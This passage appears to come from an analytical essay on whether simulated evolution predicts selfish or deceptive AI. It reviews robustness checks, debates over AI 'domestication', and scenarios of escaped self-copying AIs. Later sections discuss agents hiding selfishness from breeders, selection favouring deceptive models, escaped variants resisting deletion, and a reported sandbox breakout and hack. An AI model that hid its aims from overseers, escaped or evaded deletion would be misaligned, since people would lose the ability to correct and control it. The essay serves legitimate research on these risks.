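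A trait may fail to evolve even when the agents can encode it. The neural networks in the prisoner's dilemma could encode tit for tat but never produced a cooperative population. An experimenter who had tried only networks might have concluded that selection doesn't favour cooperation in this game. Modellers can check for this problem by starting some runs with hand-built agents that have the trait, in a world designed to reward it. If the trait disappears even there, its absence from other runs is little evidence that selection doesn't favour it.

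### How to check a result

Simulations can still be useful, since researchers found most of these problems by running more simulations. Six kinds of check would catch many of the problems.

One check is a neutral control, like the one that revealed a possible mutation bias in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. In the tag model, it would show how often mutation alone produces agents that refuse to donate.

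Researchers should also repeat the experiment with several representations, including at least two that can express the same behaviour but mutate differently. To compare the results, they need a description of behaviour that doesn't depend on the encoding, such as the "fingerprints" Ashlock, Kim and Leahy use to summarise how a strategy plays.

A parameter sweep repeats the simulation across many settings. Ishibuchi and colleagues tried 49 combinations of neighbourhood sizes and ran each 1,000 times. The number of runs grows quickly as settings are added. Six settings with five values each give 15,625 combinations, or 468,750 runs at 30 runs per combination. With Pilgrim and colleagues' market, that would take over 230 million answers from a language model. Researchers can reduce the computation by sampling combinations at random and by using simpler agents first to find out which settings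 matter.

The sweep should include the length of the run. To test whether a run is long enough, modellers can start some populations at opposite extremes, such as all patient and all impatient. If the populations still differ at the end, the run was too short to show the long-run result. This test works only if mutation can turn any type of agent into any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that without mutation, a population of identical agents never changes.

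Independent reimplementation means that someone else rewrites the program from its published description. *Aligning simulation models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) calls comparing two models "docking". *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) reports that, apart from a few classics, nobody but the original developer has replicated most models of this kind. Those who try often get results that differ from the original. Radax and Rengs rebuilt Joshua Epstein's model of the prisoner's dilemma and got similar patterns, but their numbers matched only in part, which suggested that the original contained unstated assumptions. In *Replicating complex agent based models, a formidable task* (2017), versions of one model on two software platforms produced different trends and led to different conclusions. If an experiment uses a company's language model, nobody can repeat it exactly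 once the company withdraws the model.

Before the main runs, researchers can also register their predictions, the run length, the measure and the result that would count against those predictions. Ashlock and colleagues admit that their 2.8-point threshold for cooperation is somewhat arbitrary. Choosing such a threshold in advance prevents researchers from picking the one that gives the most striking result.

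Finally, a simulation should reproduce a case that someone has already solved mathematically, such as the growth-plus-mortality rule for patience. If the agents' discount factor settles far from the rule's prediction, the program probably contains a mistake or a strong mutation bias. Modellers can also use mathematics to find new experiments. Galan and Izquierdo, for example, tried a larger reward for defecting because of their equations. But they checked each such result by simulation, because the equations left out the details of reproduction, which turned out to affect whether the norm survived.

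## Do findings from simulated evolution carry over to real AI?

A result can pass every robustness check and still hold only for the simulated programs. To apply it to real AI systems, we need to know which features of the simulation produced it and whether those systems share them. Researchers disagree about how to find this out, partly because they disagree about what a simulation of evolution is.

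### Experiments or thought experiments?

Canino-Koning and colleagues say that programs in Avida evolve rather than simulate evolution, because they copy themselves, mutate and compete. In their view, a run is a true experiment whose outcome nobody arranges in advance. Evolution in software sometimes reaches the same solutions as evolution in nature. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that evolved to support their limbs with a stiff, bone-like material, which allowed the limbs to be longer and thinner.

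*Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* instead treats a simulation as a thought experiment whose conclusion follows from its premises but is too hard to work out in one's head, so people run the program.

If a simulation run is an experiment, it shows how one kind of creature evolved, and applying the result to AI is like applying a result about bacteria to elephants. If it is a thought experiment, it shows what follows from certain assumptions, and it applies to AI only if those assumptions are true of AI. *Empiricism in Artificial Life* (Silverman and Bullock, 2004) discusses a further doubt about whether artificial life can supply new data about life before people agree on how to define it. The forecasts about AI avoid this problem because they are about selection, which has a clear definition.

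In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) argues that calling a study an experiment or a simulation doesn't settle how much we can infer from it. One of Parke's examples is Richard Lenski's 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria, which have been evolving in a laboratory since 1988. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of them had risen about a hundredfold. Genes that raise the mutation rate had "hitchhiked", spreading because they happened to be in the same genomes as useful mutations. The researchers inferred that this could also happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which are close relatives of the laboratory bacteria.

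They also used these populations to suggest an explanation for sudden changes in the fossil record. In one population, average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, then grew by over 25% in the next 100. Applying this explanation to a fossil species requires that useful mutations were rare and that the species had used up its existing variation, but not that it resembled bacteria.

Parke's approach works well for AI. In this case, hitchhiking, a finding from bacteria, carries over better than survival of the flattest, a finding from software. Hitchhiking requires only that offspring inherit the whole genome together, and a company that copies its best model copies all of that model's traits. If a model with a valuable new skill is also dishonest, its dishonesty will spread too, unless someone trains it away. Survival of the flattest requires frequent harmful copying errors. Virologists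 have confirmed it in viruses, but it has little bearing on AI models, which people copy exactly.

### Is AI domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

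They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They expect developers to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might breed AIs to be as lethal as possible.

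This is a good objection to inferring selfishness from Lewontin's conditions alone, but it shows only what breeders will try to select, which isn't always what they get. For example, Ofria tried to breed organisms that copied themselves no faster than their ancestors, and got organisms that hid their speed.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues draw on decades of digital evolution experiments to argue that breeding can fail and control can erode. They say farmers selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't help an animal escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. An organism can also be dangerous without much intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it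 infects.

Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for skill for decades without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while many AI agents can write code and use the internet. It does show that programs can become more skilled without coming to desire power, but the objection is also about the ability to escape.

The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues think that selection by many users, hobbyists and competitors looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the various dog breeds, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. This seems right about the average AI, but with many breeders, nobody can remove a dangerous trait from the whole population, and a few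 careless breeders may be enough to preserve it.

Boudry published a shorter version of these arguments in *PNAS*, which had published *Evolvable AI*. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026, appealing to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. They also conceded that evolution didn't cause the unauthorised self-copying they cite.

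Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology, and blames it for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. Müller and colleagues point out that breeders can test only outward behaviour, and Boudry answers that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. Unlike a dog, however, an AI might know that it is in a breeding trial.

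The argument about precaution concerns policy and doesn't help predict what will evolve. The two sides disagree less about the science than they seem to. Both think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They mainly disagree about how close we are to an ecosystem scenario.

### Would an escaped AI evolve?

An AI that copies itself without permission doesn't necessarily evolve. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without mutating, so there are no differences for selection to act on. An escaped AI would evolve only if its copies varied, perhaps because it rewrote its prompts or trained the copies further.

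Even programs that copy themselves with variation may not evolve. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched 3 billion random Avida programs and found 170 that could copy themselves, about one in 18 million. They concluded that such programs are likely, but not certain, to be able to evolve.

Copying also uses resources. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) points out that in most evolutionary game models, reproduction happens to agents between rounds. Its own programs start random and must compute, interact and copy themselves on a single energy budget. This is closer to the situation of an escaped AI, which would need computing power both to think and to multiply. In such a setting, an agent that reasons carefully about its distant descendants has fewer resources left to produce them, which counts against Hanson's prediction unless the reasoning helps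 its lineage enough to make up for what it uses.

If escaped AIs did evolve, attempts to delete them would select for those that are hardest to delete. Suppose that each week every escaped agent turns into ten, and defenders then delete 99% of them. A population of 10,000 would shrink to 1,000 after one week and to a single agent after four. But if the defenders could delete only half the copies of some variant, ten agents of that variant would grow fivefold each week and number 6,250 after four weeks.

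Müller and colleagues conclude that people's control of AI reproduction must be absolute and complete. The requirement in this example is slightly less demanding, because defenders only have to delete more than 90% of every variant that appears. Similarly, people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everybody, although Boudry points out that it is the only infectious disease they have eradicated after centuries of effort.

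Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans are an exception, having driven many large animals to extinction. Boudry attributes this to the intelligence gap between humans and those animals, and expects well-behaved AIs to help people against escaped ones. The predictions about selfishness and deception are meant partly to settle whether AIs would give that help.

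### Designed changes and borrowed ideas

Most digital organisms vary by random mutation, while people and AIs can change AI systems on purpose. Boudry and Friederich add that a designer can make large changes at once, or even start from scratch. Harris's model allows for this, but most of the other simulations don't.

The finding that selection keeps mutation rates too low is weak evidence about AIs that design their successors, because a good designer might be able to skip unfit intermediate genomes in one step instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. A desire for descendants can also appear more easily through design, since a designer can write it into a successor. But it will appear only if some designer wants it there or adds it by mistake.

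Designed changes make deception harder to study too. Boudry argues that deceptive behaviour lowers an AI's fitness because companies retrain models that show it and select against it in later releases. But retraining belongs to the copying term of the Price equation, not the selection term, so released models can become more honest even when selection favours deception. Suppose models that mislead people win more users, so that selection raises the rate of misleading answers by 3 percentage points per generation, while retraining lowers it by 5. The rate would fall by 2 points per generation. If an AI then escaped and nobody retrained it, the rate would rise by 3 points per generation.

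AIs can also inherit what their predecessors learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this as one reason AI could evolve faster than living things. Such inheritance also weakens Samuelson and Swinkels's case for built-in appetites.

Ideas also spread between lineages when one company adopts another's methods. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. That is true of selection among lineages, but the borrowed methods can themselves spread or die out. A training method that makes models flatter their users might spread through the whole industry without any one lineage of models displacing the others. Borrowing also makes Hanson's prediction less definite. If a new model is built on one company's weights using another's training methods, it isn't clear which company's models it descends from.

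### Agents that understand how people select them

A selfish agent that knows how its breeders choose may hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree that this could happen, but say it is a nearly circular explanation of why AIs become selfish, because the agent has to be selfish already. They add that natural selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

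They are right that hiding doesn't explain where selfishness comes from, but it does undermine their confidence in domestication. If selfish and unselfish agents behave equally well while people watch, breeding favours neither, so selfishness produced by training can persist, though breeding won't increase it. This resembles the substitution problem, in which agents with different aims leave the same number of copies.

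Simulations could include such agents by telling them the selection rule, as Vallinder and Hughes did. Comparing these runs with runs where agents don't know the rule would show how much that knowledge matters.

### What counts as one agent?

In a simulation, the programmer decides what counts as an individual. In AI, the boundary is less clear because thousands of conversations can run on the same weights, and one product can combine many models. Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Rana and Singh take a regulator's perspective and want risk assessments to cover both the model and the whole system around it.

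Whether selection is predicted to favour selfishness depends on the unit being selected. If people copy or discard a set of weights as a whole, a single conversation gains nothing by competing with other conversations on the same weights, just as a liver cell gains nothing by competing with the rest of the body. Selection could still favour models that exploit other models or people.

A language model's future spread can depend on how well it deceives people, though the link is weaker and slower than in Avida. If people keep using a model that misleads them, its developer has a reason to build the next one in the same way. Boudry's conclusion that language models can't deceive in the biological sense is too strong, because it rests on there being no such link.

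Boudry also distinguishes the persistent drives of evolved creatures from the narrow goals of programmed systems, and says that a language model waits until someone asks it for something. Heylighen similarly argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts. One reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an agent can pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody wanted, which makes it much less reassuring that models wait for instructions. It doesn't show that the agents had a drive to survive or reproduce.

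### What if competition ends?

Most simulations keep selecting until the experimenter stops them. In the real world, agents might stop the competition themselves. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win territory.

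Assadi describes three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage, separate powers could agree not to use them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its rivals. Suppose a world government has a 50% chance, agreement has a 50% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence has a 50% chance if there is neither. There is then a 12.5% chance that all three are absent. If competition always prevails in their absence, an evolutionary future is at least that likely.

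Advanced AI might make it easier to stop values from changing. Assadi notes that AIs needn't age or die, could protect their goals with error correction, and could be reset to an earlier version if those goals drifted. The values that last would then be the ones agents had when competition ended, which might have come from training, people's choices or earlier selection. Simulations of unlimited competition would be a poor guide to those values.

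### Longer runs and new challenges

The forecasts are about very long competition, but short runs can reveal only strong selection. If we ignore chance, a variant that leaves 1% more copies than its rivals takes about 920 generations to go from 1% of a population to 99%. With an advantage of 0.01%, it takes about 92,000. To do it in 25 generations, it needs an advantage of about 44%. Digital organisms are useful because they reproduce within seconds, whereas Lenski's bacteria took about 22 years to reach 50,000 generations.

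But extra time doesn't help much if a population has stopped producing anything new. Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing novelty, and simulated evolution often stalls. According to Canino-Koning and colleagues, populations tend to cluster at a fitness peak once they find one, and then explore much less. Changing the environment gets them exploring again, but if the experimenter makes all the changes, the population faces only challenges the experimenter has thought of.

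Rivals can create new challenges for one another too. Tierra's hosts, parasites and cheaters did so without Ray's help, although they competed only over copying code and getting processor time. Very capable agents could also invent technologies, make laws and redesign themselves, each of which would change what their rivals faced.

Whether a simulation keeps producing new situations matters less for testing claims about patience than for testing claims about valuing descendants. The growth-plus-mortality rule for patience applies whatever agents invent, but an explicit desire for descendants is useful mainly when old habits fail. A simulation that has stopped producing new situations is therefore biased against Hanson's prediction that selection will favor such a desire.

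The real world may eventually stall as well. Assadi argues that rapid technological change keeps selection from running to completion, because what succeeds at one level of technology may fail at the next. If technology stops advancing, selection will have much more time, but agents will also meet fewer new situations, so simple habits may serve them as well as an explicit goal. Hanson's prediction is most likely to hold if progress is slow enough for selection to keep up but agents still meet new conditions, for example as they spread to other stars.
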